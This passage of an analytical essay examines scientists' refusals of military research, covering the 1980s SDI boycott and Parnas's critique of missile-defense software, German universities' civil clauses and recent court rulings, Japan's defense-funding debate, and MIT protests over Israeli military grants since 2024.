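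The pledge spread quickly. By October it had reached more than forty campuses, and most of the physics faculty had signed at twelve of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that 75% of Princeton's physicists had signed, but only a third of Harvard's. By May 1986 the organizers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, including 57% of the faculty in the top twenty physics departments. The final total was nearly 7,000, including 21 Nobel laureates, according to *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* by Kogut, one of the Illinois organizers.

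Many signers probably gave up little by pledging to refuse SDI money. Two of the most famous, the particle theorist Steven Weinberg and the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, were unlikely to need funding for missile defense. Refusal was much harder in government and industrial laboratories, where staff had little control over who funded their work and a pledge could mean promising to resign. Scientists there instead wrote *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

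### Why Parnas resigned

Physicists led the pledge, but David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, made the most detailed case against SDI's software. He had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years. On June 28, 1985, he resigned from the Eastport panel and submitted eight short essays with his resignation letter. Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody would ever have good grounds to trust the system.

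He began with how software differs from older kinds of engineering. An engineer can test a beam with a few weights and infer how it will behave under the weights in between, because a small change in weight has only a small effect on the beam. In software, a tiny change can have an enormous effect, and a large program has too many possible states for anyone to test them all. Programmers therefore make software dependable by using it, finding the errors and correcting them. During the Vietnam War they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried military computers. They would have no time to correct errors during a nuclear war that might last half an hour.

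SDI had other features that made the problem worse:

- Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet weapons and decoys that the Soviets could falsify on the day.
- The attack would destroy some of the computers and communication links, and no one could predict which.
- The software would have to meet strict deadlines without anyone knowing in advance how much computing the battle would require.
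- Different teams would keep changing the programs for individual sensors and weapons, and each change could cause errors elsewhere.

Parnas then considered possible remedies. He had helped the Navy rebuild one of its programs using the best academic methods, but the project, planned for two to four years, was still unfinished after eight. Mathematical proofs of correctness worked only for small programs, well under 500 lines in the cases he had seen, and SDI had no reliable specification to check a proof against. He had even less faith in the AI of the time, because its developers kept adding rules for cases the old rules had missed, which made the software's failures unpredictable.

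None of this proves that SDI would have failed. Parnas claimed that even if the system happened to work, the country would have no reason to rely on it. If he was right, the United States would have had to keep its own missiles, which would have defeated Reagan's main purpose.

Parnas objected to taking money for something he thought impossible, not to weapons work in general. He remained a consultant to the Navy after resigning, according to The New York Times (1985). Some people told him they knew the software couldn't be built but wanted SDI to continue because it might fund good research. He asked whether that was honest, since taxpayers were paying in the hope of a shield. He declined to answer, saying he was no expert on moral questions, but a page later he wrote that there was "no justification" for keeping up the pretense to get research money.

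Parnas's reasons were narrower than those of the pledge's organizers, who also thought SDI made nuclear war more likely. A scientist who thought the shield could work could agree with everything Parnas said about honesty and still take the money.

### The replies

The rest of the panel reported in December 1985 that the necessary software was within reach of technology that could be developed "within the next several years". Like Parnas, they expected errors in any program of this size and didn't think proofs, AI or automatic programming would be enough. They also harshly criticized SDI's contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and assuming that software could be added cheaply afterward.

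The panel proposed replacing the single, tightly coordinated system with many battle groups that could each fight with little help from the others. It estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20% in certain cases and caused many of the difficulties in testing. Engineers could test a small part of a loosely coordinated system and infer how the whole would perform, much as the Air Force infers the reliability of its missiles from individual test flights. They could also run huge numbers of simulated battles, including some on equipment already in orbit.

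This is a serious answer, but it depends on the battle groups failing independently. As the panel noted, one missile's malfunction rarely causes another's. But if every battle group ran the same software, a single mistake could disable them all. That December, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that backup copies protect much better against broken parts than against design flaws. Simulations have a similar limit, since they include only attacks somebody has thought of.

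The two sides also had different standards of success. The panel didn't expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought SDI would be useful if it made Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. An SDI official complained in 1986 that physicists wrongly believed the goal was a perfect defense, but Reagan had offered the public much more than a partial one.

Other defenders were more optimistic. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science made even the most complex programs impossible to verify. That is true, but Parnas's point was about what programmers could do in practice. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at Bell Laboratories, compared SDI to the telephone network, which is also large and complex. But telephone engineers work in a predictable environment and can repair the network after it fails.

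In 1988 Congress's technology advisers largely agreed with Parnas. After almost two years of study, the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a real attack, as the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, rejected the finding. The United States never built the full system, so the prediction was never tested.

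### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Computer scientists had begun to organize before SDI existed. In 1981, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started a mailing list about nuclear war, which grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). The laboratory suited this because it was known as a place to do computing research without having to seek DARPA money. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) recounts this history.

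The members disagreed about whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it wouldn't work. Lucy Suchman, who four decades later co-wrote the study of DoD calls for proposals discussed earlier, often led these conversations. The group mostly made the technical argument, on which its members could speak as experts, and later circulated Parnas's essays.

CPSR also opposed DARPA's Strategic Computing program, which included a system to help manage naval battles. In 1984 Suchman and two other CPSR leaders, Severo Ornstein and Brian Smith, warned that AI could act inappropriately in situations its designers had not foreseen, and argued against using it for decisions with potentially devastating consequences. They failed to stop the program, which cost about $1 billion over ten years and had broad support among computer scientists, including some of their colleagues at Xerox. DARPA's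 managers knew the field and had included the military applications partly to satisfy generals and Congress, so many researchers saw the program mainly as a source of money for AI.

CPSR's argument about unreliability weakens as the technology improves. It also gives researchers little reason to refuse money for making military AI more predictable.

### Did SDI run short of researchers?

The boycott didn't withhold enough labor to matter. SDI's university division said it received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The 3,000 figure came from an SDI spokesman and matches the roughly 3,000 inquiries that followed the 1985 recruiting drive, so some of the proposals may have been only expressions of interest. Even if half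 were, SDI would still have had five proposals for every award. Gronlund herself conceded that many people were willing to do the work.

The count isn't enough to tell whether the best candidates stayed away. Ionson said most signers worked in fields SDI didn't need. The claim was self-serving but probably true of many physicists. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* reports that an electrical engineer at Cornell, where the pledge began, used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

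SDI did very little basic research and relied much more on companies and large laboratories. According to a letter in MIT's student newspaper, SDI already paid for about a quarter of the research at Lincoln Laboratory. To slow the program by withholding labor, the organizers would have needed engineers at these companies and laboratories to join the boycott, and those engineers had the most to lose by refusing.

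### Did Congress and the public take notice?

The pledge was more successful as a signal. A petition can exaggerate opposition, because people who disagree simply don't sign. To check, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* gives the results:

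| Physicists' views in the 1986 poll | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic laboratory research on SDI | 77% | 21% |
| Testing SDI systems | 43% | 49% |
| Deploying SDI systems | 23% | 62% |

The opposition to deployment was real, but most physicists supported the kind of research that the signers refused to do. Some critics of the boycott shared the signers' doubts about SDI. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, was deeply concerned about the program's goals but warned against putting pressure on colleagues. The Nobel laureate Arno Penzias refused to sign a separate statement against SDI because he had not studied the program and thought it dishonest to lend his credentials to either side. That is a fair criticism of anyone who signed without studying missile defense, but in the poll, opposition was strongest among physicists who said they knew the most about SDI.

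SDI officials noticed the boycott. Two of them failed to appear at a session on SDI at the Physical Society's meeting in April 1986, and another said the session had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI". Donald Hicks, a senior DoD official, had already told the Senate that he didn't much want DoD money to go to people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research, so signers could reasonably fear losing other military grants.

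It is much harder to show that the signal changed anything in Congress. Kogut claimed that the campaign had convinced many members, but he had helped organize it. The administration wanted $26 billion for SDI over five years, including $4.8 billion for fiscal 1987, according to the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on SDI* (1986). The program ended up costing about $22 billion over eight years, according to Finn and DuPont, so it grew far more slowly than planned. But Congress had other reasons to limit spending, such as large deficits and fears that SDI would break arms control treaties. The pledge probably made it somewhat easier for skeptical members to oppose the spending, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

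Public opinion barely moved. In a CBS News and New York Times poll in January 1985, 62% of Americans thought such a missile defense system could work. In November, after Parnas had resigned and the pledge had spread to dozens of campuses, 58% still did, a drop little larger than chance could produce.

The critics did better at informing people who wanted to understand the problem, and Parnas probably contributed more to this than the thousands of signatures. His essays gave reasons that other experts could check and dispute, whereas a signature showed Congress only that a physicist disapproved. CPSR took a slide show on the risks of military computing around the country, and in 1985 it held a debate between Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the Eastport panel. Long after SDI ended, Bowyer (2002) used that debate as the core of a course module on the ethics of safety-critical software.

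## Do civil clauses keep military research out of universities?

The boycott of SDI depended on thousands of scientists each making a promise, whereas many German universities have made one promise that covers everyone who works there. This promise, called a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), commits a university to do only peaceful, civilian research, according to *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten*, an article by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union. About 70 German institutions, nearly one in five, have such a clause, according to *Militärische Forschung an Unis*, an article in the left-leaning newspaper taz. Most of these clauses have proved much weaker than they sound.

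### Bremen and Darmstadt

The University of Bremen adopted the first German civil clause in May 1986. The state government wanted the university to take up space research, and the Academic Senate, its highest decision-making body, suspected that some of the work would be military. It accepted the new field but attached the clause, according to the student body AStA der Universität Bremen (2014). The Senate rejected any part in research "with military use or objectives" and called on university members to refuse topics and funding that "can serve armament purposes".

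The Technical University of Darmstadt chose milder wording in 2012. Under its constitution, research, teaching and study "are committed exclusively to peaceful goals and should serve civilian purposes". AStA TU Darmstadt's *Eine Zivilklausel an der TU Darmstadt*, the motion behind the clause, also calls for technical systems to be developed with the aim of civilian use.

Darmstadt's clause deliberately distinguishes goals from purposes. Its commitment to peaceful goals is absolute, but it uses only the word "should" for civilian purposes. Hubig (2012), a philosopher who wrote about the Darmstadt debate, argued that violence restricts freedom, so a commitment to peace as a goal takes no freedom away from anyone. A purpose is the result someone is trying to achieve, and it can be civilian or military. For example, a robot that clears mines for an army could have a peaceful goal and a military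 purpose. The university says the clause does not rule out military research in principle, according to WNOZ's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest*, a newspaper report on clauses in the state of Hesse.

Bremen's clause is much broader than Darmstadt's because it covers any topic that could help someone build weapons, and it covers funding as well as topics. Darmstadt has the clearer procedure. Researchers can ask its ethics commission whether a proposal complies, and the commission can attach conditions. But according to TU Darmstadt's guidance, researchers use a checklist to decide for themselves whether to apply to the commission. Neither clause sets a penalty for ignoring it.

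Bremen's clause did not keep arms research out of the university. After press reports, the university's leadership had to admit at least a dozen cases between 2003 and 2011, according to Grüne Bremen's *Ein Signal für den globalen Frieden* (2012), a Green Party motion. The Academic Senate reaffirmed the clause by a very large majority in January 2012, and in 2015 the state wrote a version into its higher education law. Under that version, universities pursue "exclusively peaceful purposes" and should spend outside money only on projects that serve those purposes. An article in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), a journal for computer scientists concerned with peace, still called on the university to implement its clause correctly.

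The Technical University of Berlin had the strictest written rules. According to *Bestehende Zivilklauseln*, a collection of clauses compiled by the campaign group Hochschulen für den Frieden, the university's 1991 clause provided that everyone applying for a research project was to declare that it did not serve military ends, and that the university would refuse to employ staff with outside money for arms research.

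### Whose freedom does the constitution protect?

The German constitution guarantees freedom of research. Opponents of civil clauses argue that a professor who wants to work on defense has a right to do so, and that a public university can't take that right away. Supporters reply that a university may decide what its research is for. Gössner (2024) argues that academic freedom allows a university to limit itself, and that doing so fits the constitution's commitment to peace. Tim Sültenfuß, a Left Party politician in Bremen, adds that a clause protects researchers' freedom when pressure to do military work is growing.

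Some universities avoid the conflict by saying that their clauses aren't binding. Goethe University Frankfurt says its own constitution can't restrict the free choice of topics, which the German constitution guarantees. The University of Kassel described its clause as having "only the character of an appeal", according to WNOZ's *Zivilklausel an Uni Kassel*. This makes a clause easier to defend in court, but it then works only on people who already agree with it or who don't want to upset their colleagues.

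Since August 2024, Bavarian law has barred universities from limiting research to civilian uses and has allowed researchers to put their results to military use for Germany or its NATO allies. Under the same law, universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, and must do so if the state's science ministry, at the Bundeswehr's request, finds it necessary for national security. The ban had little immediate effect because, according to Gössner, no Bavarian university had a civil clause.

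A teachers' union and about 200 other plaintiffs challenged the law, and Bavaria's constitutional court ruled on March 3, 2026. The judgment, the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), had a different result for each part of the law:

- Compulsory cooperation is void. Only the federal parliament can legislate on defense, and the duty also violated academic freedom.
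- The general instruction that universities should cooperate stands.
- The challenge to the ban on civil clauses was inadmissible, because the plaintiffs had not shown how the ban might violate a fundamental right. The ban remains in force, but the court did not uphold it on the merits.

The judges nevertheless indicated that academic freedom does not protect a university's decision to adopt a civil clause, because a clause closes off some research. They reasoned that a ban on clauses increases the freedom of individual researchers by removing a restriction that their university could otherwise impose. The court left open whether the ban violates universities' separate right to govern themselves, because only a university could bring that claim and none had joined the case.

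The court treated a researcher whose university has no civil clause as free to choose. But if most of the money in her field were military, she might have less real choice than under a clause that pushed her university to find other funding. The judgment is also based on Bavaria's constitution, so it doesn't decide whether clauses in other states are lawful. It does support refusal by individuals, because the judges stressed that researchers remain free to work only for civilian purposes.

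### Retreat in other states

North Rhine-Westphalia added a civil clause to its higher education law in 2014. This probably explains part of the increase in the number of universities with civil clauses since Humanistische Union counted 14 at around that time. In 2019 the state dropped the requirement but let universities keep their clauses, according to *Zivilklausel*, a background report by the public radio station Deutschlandfunk. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 increased the pressure on universities to drop them. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, said in 2023 that civil clauses were out of date and that universities should abolish them.

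In November 2026 Kassel's senate, where professors hold nine of the seventeen seats, removed the reference to civilian purposes from the university's constitution. The new text commits the university to preserving peace, avoiding war and strengthening the liberal democratic order, and says its research "should" serve peaceful purposes. In an earlier student ballot with a turnout of about 19%, 82% voted to keep the old clause, according to *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel*, a news agency report. Students occupied a lecture hall after the senate's vote. Frankfurt, Darmstadt and Geisenheim, the other three Hessian institutions with clauses, have no plans to change theirs. Geisenheim specializes in wine, food and horticulture, so its clause rules out very little research it would otherwise do.

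Bremen's clause is at greater risk. In July 2026 a legal opinion by Volker Epping, a law professor and president of the University of Hannover, found it unconstitutional. The state's science senator, Henrike Müller, commissioned the opinion. She had proposed putting the clause into law a decade earlier but now calls it out of date. In September the state parliament rejected a motion to delete the clause, but in December two opposition parties announced that they would challenge it before the state's constitutional court, according to taz's *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*. The clause remains law unless the court strikes it down or the parliament repeals it.

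A draft law in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern asks universities to work toward a peaceful and sustainable world. MOPO's *Streit um Hochschulgesetz* reports that, according to the state's science ministry, the wording expressly does not exclude military research. The ministry bases its reasoning on a 2025 paper by the German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the federal and state governments. On this view, military use of research isn't misuse if it defends the country and its democratic order. The federal government and all the state science ministers took part in adopting the paper. Federal policy therefore now favors military research at universities, but there does not appear to be a federal law against civil clauses.

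### An armed submarine and Pentagon money

The Technical University of Berlin helped the naval division of the arms manufacturer ThyssenKrupp develop the Modifiable Underwater Mothership, a large uncrewed submarine with interchangeable modules. The economics ministry funded the project, whose stated aim was to explore the oceans and use their resources sparingly. But in 2019 ThyssenKrupp advertised the submarine at a defense fair as able to lay mines and operate in "hunter-killer" mode, and it presented an armed version again in 2023.

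Student groups called this a breach of the clause. In a statement printed in junge Welt's *Studentengruppen*, they said the university had received €914,849 for the project's second phase, which it joined in 2021. If it did join then, the company had already been advertising military versions for two years, and the university could have found out. But according to taz, the students' full report dates the university's involvement to 2017, before the first of these fairs. Either way, neither the clause nor the applicants' declaration kept the university out. A declaration covers what the researchers intend, and they may have sincerely intended the submarine to be civilian.

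Bremen has interpreted its own clause loosely. According to taz, it counted dual-use satellite research as peaceful, along with a professorship paid for by OHB, a local space and arms company. It also counted direct cooperation with the Bundeswehr as peaceful, on the grounds that a defensive army serves peace. That last argument would allow almost any German defense project under the clause.

The clauses did not keep out American military money either. In November 2013 the public learned that the Pentagon had funded research at several German universities, including some with civil clauses. Bremen's student council, the Studierendenrat der Universität Bremen (2013), called this another breach and argued that military-funded research can't count as independent basic research. Many American universities would disagree, since US policy treats most campus research as open whichever government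 agency pays for it.

There is no well-documented case of a clause stopping a particular project in AI, robotics or security. The clauses may still have an effect, since a researcher who expects a refusal may never apply, and a company may take its project to a university without a clause. Rejected applications also rarely become public, while student groups and journalists look hard for breaches. But there is little evidence that the clauses keep military research out of universities.

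### Classifying a project on robust image recognition

Civil clauses are hardest to apply to dual-use research, which has both civilian and military uses. Jan Wörner, as president of Germany's academy of engineering, argued that all research can be used both ways, citing navigation, Earth observation and even the humanities. Supporters of the clauses answer that ethics commissions and public information about contracts can still keep research from serving military purposes.

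Suppose a professor wants to stop tampered road signs from fooling the image recognition in cars. The same method could help a military drone recognize disguised enemy vehicles. Protecting a targeting system from deception makes it better at targeting, so calling the work defensive doesn't settle whether it counts as military research. The table shows how three civil clauses, judging by their wording, would most likely apply to different versions of her project.

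| Version of the project | Bremen, 1986 | Darmstadt, 2012 | TU Berlin, 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A civilian ministry pays; the data are public photos of road signs | Refuse, because the method can serve armament purposes | Allow | Allow; she can sign the declaration |
| DARPA pays; same data, and she publishes everything | Refuse | Unclear; the ethics commission could attach conditions | Probably refuse, since the sponsor has a military purpose |
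| An arms company is a partner and supplies drone images | Refuse | Probably refuse, unless the company wants a civilian product | Refuse, unless she can show a civilian purpose |

Bremen's wording, taken literally, would rule out even the version about road signs and much of computer science. No university could apply it that way, so officials have to decide which possible uses are too remote to matter, without guidance from the clause.

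Darmstadt's commission would have to examine the professor's purpose. It could ask who chose the problem, whose data she uses, what the partner will receive, and whether she would do the same work without the military sponsor. These questions are sensible, but she supplies most of the answers, and the purpose can change after the project ends. If she publishes her code, an arms company can use it whatever the commission decided.

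A rule about funders would be easier to apply. The university could refuse money from defense ministries and arms companies, and the professor would know before writing a proposal whether she could accept a sponsor's money. The rule would allow the first version of her project and stop the other two if they brought in the sponsor's money. However, it would not have stopped the submarine project if the economics ministry was the university's only source of funding, and it would stop a purely civilian project with a military sponsor. Those errors may be acceptable to a university that mainly wants to avoid financial dependence on the military, but they are serious for one that wants to keep its research out of weapons.

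### Japan's boycott of a single funder

In Japan, scientists' opposition came to focus on one funding scheme, which makes the effect of that opposition easier to measure. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared against research for war in 1950 and again in 1967, after it emerged that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan. In 2015 the defense ministry began funding basic research with possible defense uses at universities, companies and public institutes. The Council reaffirmed its two declarations in March 2017 and criticized the scheme for letting government officials intervene too much in research. It could not forbid anyone to apply, but it urged universities to review applications for such funding.

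Universities submitted 58 applications in 2015, 23 in 2016 and 12 in 2018, even though the scheme's budget had grown greatly. Most of the fall came before the 2017 statement, so the public argument over the scheme probably mattered more than the statement. University applications rose again in the 2020s and by 2025 had passed their 2015 level.

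## What have campus protests since 2024 changed?

Japan's scientists argued mostly about whether to apply for defense money, but since 2024 protesters at American universities have tried to stop research already under way. Most of them have objected to ties with Israel, which went to war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The dispute at MIT is the best documented, and several of the disputed projects there were in computer science and robotics. One MIT professor has given up a grant, and MIT has made it harder to find out who funds the other projects.

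### The Israeli contracts at MIT

Members of the MIT Coalition for Palestine, an alliance of 19 student and faculty groups, used the university's grant-tracking software to look for money from Israel's Ministry of Defense. In *MIT Science For Genocide* (2024), they described projects on underwater surveillance, missile evasion for military aircraft, and algorithms that help drone swarms pursue escaping targets. They counted more than $3.7 million in ministry funding since 2015, according to The Intercept's *MIT Shuts Down Internal Grant Database* (2025).

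The sums in 2024 were smaller. In May, the MIT chancellor's office counted three active contracts worth $180,000. In October, *Research for human rights abuses* (2024), an opinion piece by a coalition supporter in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, put the "standing budget" at $1.6 million. The two figures may cover different things, such as one year's payments and the full value of multi-year contracts. Even the higher figure was, by the writer's estimate, only about 0.03% of MIT's research budget and about 1% of the budgets of the laboratories concerned.

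Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), led the project that drew the most protest. It was about coresets, small samples of a large data set chosen so that an algorithm gets nearly the same answer as it would from the full set. In November 2024, coalition members wrote in The Tech that she was using Israeli military money to develop algorithms for "multirobot security defense and surveillance".

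The newspaper retracted the article a month later. *NOTICE*, by the newspaper's publisher (Montemayor, 2024), listed corrections that the editors had made with direction from Rus. The US government funded the grant to support research with American allies, and Rus's partner was the University of Haifa. The work was basic mathematics and could not be used in drones in the way the coalition claimed. The coalition's writers replied that the newspaper had avoided publicly verifiable facts.

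Both sides may be right about the source of the money. The Intercept reported that the Israeli military sponsored several MIT projects with funds from the DoD, so a grant record could name the Israeli ministry even if American taxpayers paid. The likely use of the research is harder to settle. In *Letter regarding events at CSAIL*, MIT's provost and chancellor, Barnhart and Nobles, called it open, fundamental research that could improve robotics "in a wide array of fields". Military robotics is presumably one of those fields, but the coalition does not appear to have shown that anyone used Rus's results in a weapon.

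### Votes, talks and discipline

MIT undergraduates voted 1,209 to 688 in March 2024 for their student government to call for a ceasefire and condemn the university's suspension of a pro-Palestinian group. Turnout was 46%, according to The Tech's *Undergraduate Association releases 2024 election results* (2024), which doesn't mention research contracts as part of the referendum. The graduate student union did vote on research in April, resolving by 664 to 278 that MIT should stop using graduate labor "to further Israeli military objectives", according to The Tech's *Graduate Student Union passes referendum on ceasefire in Palestine* (2024). The yes votes came from about 9% of MIT's graduate students. Protesters later wrote that the student body had ratified two referendums to end the sponsorships, which seems to overstate the first and omits the low turnout in the second.

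In spring 2024, protesters camped on a lawn at MIT and got a meeting with administrators. They proposed that MIT end its Israeli research contracts and temporarily pay the affected researchers. MIT refused. In *An update*, President Kornbluth cited a "bedrock commitment to academic freedom" and complained that the students would accept nothing short of their original demands. The chancellor's office said there were "compelling reasons" not to cancel agreements that individual professors had made within the law and MIT's rules.

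Police cleared the camp in May and arrested at least ten students that month. MIT also issued interim suspensions, which take effect before the disciplinary committee hears a case (The Tech, 2024). By June 6, MIT had 66 cases in progress over campus tensions about the war, according to its *Archive of updates from campus*.

The heaviest known penalty fell on Prahlad Iyengar, a doctoral student in electrical engineering and computer science who helped run the coalition. In October 2024 he led a protest outside CSAIL and emailed its researchers to invite them to join. According to Truthout, MIT told him that he had amplified an unauthorized protest that disrupted work and led to an assault on a staff member. In December it suspended him until January 2026, as The Tech (2024) reported. Truthout says MIT based the suspension on harassment accusations, not on the email or an article he had written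 for a student magazine. In October 2025 MIT sent him a notice of expulsion. Six MIT faculty members, including Banerjee and Haslanger, wrote in *A student expulsion at MIT* that the purported basis this time was a magazine article.

### What ended at MIT

Rus's grant ended in November 2024, when its fixed four-year term expired, for reasons "unrelated to any pressure", according to a letter from Kornbluth that the television station WHDH published. The coalition continued to target Rus, putting up "Wanted" posters with her face on them in December, according to The Algemeiner's *MIT Jewish Alumni Group Urges Action on Campus Antisemitism After Smear Campaign*. In July 2025 someone painted threats against Israeli soldiers and veterans on the building that houses CSAIL. MIT said police arrested a suspect who had no affiliation with the university.

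The protesters' one clear success came that summer, when Markus Buehler, a professor of civil engineering, withdrew from an Israeli military grant shortly after a student group publicized it on Instagram. The Intercept's *MIT Professor Cancels Israeli Military Grant After Student Pressure* (2025) credits the students, but it quotes no explanation from Buehler, so the main evidence for their influence is the timing. Buehler made the decision himself, and MIT kept its policy of not interfering with such contracts.

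Protesters also claimed a victory over the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin when several funds it had paid for at MIT, which supported faculty collaborations and student trips abroad, ended. MIT replied that Lockheed had made the decision and still worked with professors and programs across the campus. Lockheed ended the funds for Germany, Poland, Switzerland and the Netherlands as well as Israel, which fits MIT's account better than the explanation that the company withdrew because of protests over Gaza.

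MIT now discloses less about its research funding than it did before the protests. It cut off access to the grant software after the coalition's report and tightened the restrictions in 2025, when students found a way around them. Campus police then issued a trespass order against a lecturer, citing unauthorized access to data. In June 2025 MIT also took down the Brown Book, its public list of research sponsors and the professors they paid. A spokesperson said this brought MIT into line with "typical practice", according to The Tech's *Office of the Vice President of Finance removes access* (2025). Old editions are still in the archives, and papers still name their funders, but a student may now have to ask her supervisor who pays for her work.

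### Investments, partners and recruiters

Campaigners often combine several demands under the slogan of cutting ties, and a university could meet one without meeting the others. For example, it could sell its shares in Boeing and still do research for the company.

| Demand | What it would change | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End research contracts | Who pays for research | One MIT professor gave up one grant |
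| Sell investments | Which companies the university owns shares in | Student votes in favor at Cornell and Yale, with no sale known to have followed |
| Disclose sponsors | Who can see where the money comes from | MIT withdrew its public list |
| End recruitment | Which employers can look for staff on campus | No known success; MIT still works with Lockheed |

Nearly 47% of Cornell undergraduates voted in an April 2024 referendum, and a majority of those voters supported a ceasefire and selling investments in a list of weapons manufacturers, according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2024). Almost half of Yale's undergraduates took part in a similar vote, but students do not control the endowment, and The Nation's *Yale Students Voted to Divest, but What’s Next is Unclear* found no agreed next step. Cornell's graduate union did not need the university's consent to pledge support for members who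 refuse funding tied to Israel, a pledge reported in Middle East Eye's *Cornell student union pledges solidarity with Palestine and commits to BDS movement*.

In Canada, students have voted on ending partnerships with Israeli universities, a broader demand than ending military contracts. At the University of Waterloo, 5,942 students voted to sever a partnership with the Technion, an Israeli technical university, because of its role in developing military technology. The opposing campaign said the joint projects included lung therapy for infants and water purification, according to the student newspaper Imprint. At the University of British Columbia, a 2026 referendum question covered all academic collaborations with the universities it named, including student exchanges, according to the *Open Letter on the 2026 Student Referendum* from the AMS, the student society. There is no clear sign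 that either university has ended its partnerships.

### American defense money

Protesters have said much less about the far larger sums that American universities receive from their own government. Before the Gaza protests, The Nation complained in an editorial that campuses had stopped debating military research even as the Pentagon expanded its AI work there. One of its examples was the Air Force and MIT AI Accelerator, which started with $15 million, about four times what the coalition counted from Israel over roughly a decade.

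*Examining UC Irvine's defense research network* (Kahf, 2026) covered the university's defense research in the campus newspaper. The coverage does not appear to have led to an organized demand that Irvine give up its defense awards, or to any change by the university.

MIT could easily have replaced the Israeli money, so income was probably not why it refused the protesters' demand. A campaign against DoD funding would face the same arguments about academic freedom at universities that also need the money.

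### Who decides what a colleague may study?

The protesters mainly argue that a university lends its people and its name to a military when it accepts that military's research money, and that MIT should not do this for an army accused of grave crimes against civilians. They also accuse MIT of inconsistency. The day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, MIT ended its relationship with Skoltech, a research university near Moscow that it had helped to found. That stopped 45 grants worth $14 million in 26 research groups. MIT had also ended partnerships with the oil company Saudi Aramco after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

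A faculty committee set up during the Saudi dispute recommended rejecting any partner that engaged in gross violations of human rights. Protesters treat this as MIT policy, although by their own account the university never formally adopted it. A partnership that MIT's leaders created also differs from a contract that a professor arranged. But the professors who lost Skoltech grants had no more say than Rus would have had, so MIT doesn't think academic freedom always prevents it from ending grants.

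Opponents answer that if a majority can cancel a colleague's grant, no one who works on an unpopular subject is safe, including critics of the military. Ghachem (2024), an MIT professor, objected that this defense stretches academic freedom "from the realm of ideas to the choice of institutional partners" and to funding. His distinction is useful because Rus could have studied coresets with other money, and MIT gave the Skoltech researchers transitional funding to continue their work. It is less helpful when a campaign targets the partner, because the people a scientist works with are part of the research. Ending the Technion partnership would therefore restrict researchers more directly than refusing a defense ministry's money.

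The other objection is that the campaigns are discriminatory. A Jewish alumni group at MIT called the treatment of Rus antisemitic, and the opposing campaign at Waterloo criticized a "disproportionate focus" on Israel. Protesters reply that Israel's military was the only foreign one funding research at MIT. *Response to President Kornbluth's May 3rd letter*, by MIT Jews for Collective Liberation, shows that some Jewish students, staff and faculty supported the protesters. Under one draft agreement from the spring of 2024, MIT would have written general rules for foreign sponsors and tested them on the Israeli contracts. A general rule reasonably answers the charge of singling out one country, provided the university also applies it to others.

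Singling out a person is unjustified. Several professors had Israeli contracts, but only Rus's face is known to have appeared on "Wanted" posters. Ashoori, Barnett and colleagues (2025), 25 members of an MIT faculty group, wrote that threats and vandalism are attacks on academic freedom. Protesters have invoked academic freedom too. The Middle East Studies Association defended Iyengar on those grounds in its *Letter to MIT expressing concern about its disciplinary action against Prahlad Iyengar* (2024). Kornbluth (2025) maintained that MIT had restricted an issue of the student magazine to prevent harassment and intimidation, not because people found it objectionable. Even so, it is awkward for a university to defend open inquiry after restricting its critics' magazine.

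### If a sponsor becomes controversial during a grant

Suppose an AI safety laboratory is in the second year of a three-year DARPA grant when the United States enters a war that many of the university's students oppose. If the university acted as MIT has, it would probably defend the grant and let it run. A student vote would be unlikely to end the grant, but the university's leaders could end it overnight, as MIT's did with Skoltech. The head of the laboratory could also withdraw, as Buehler did, but the students and staff paid from the grant would then need other funding.

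Before accepting an award, a laboratory could ask its university for a written promise of transitional funding, and tell students that they may move to other projects if they come to object to the sponsor. It could also publish the original source of the money, the terms and what the sponsor will receive. People at MIT argued for months about who had funded Rus's work and what it was for. Publishing this won't satisfy anyone who objects to the sponsor itself, but it lets students decide whether to join with that information.

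A small grant may not be worth the trouble. By the protesters' estimate, the Israeli contracts made up about 1% of the laboratories' budgets, yet one of them led to protests, threats and extra police patrols at CSAIL. Renewal is the easiest time to end a grant, because nobody loses a salary they were already promised. According to the coalition, two of the Israeli sponsorships at MIT were renewed after the war began, and a third came up for renewal in December 2024.

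## Does defense money steer what researchers study?

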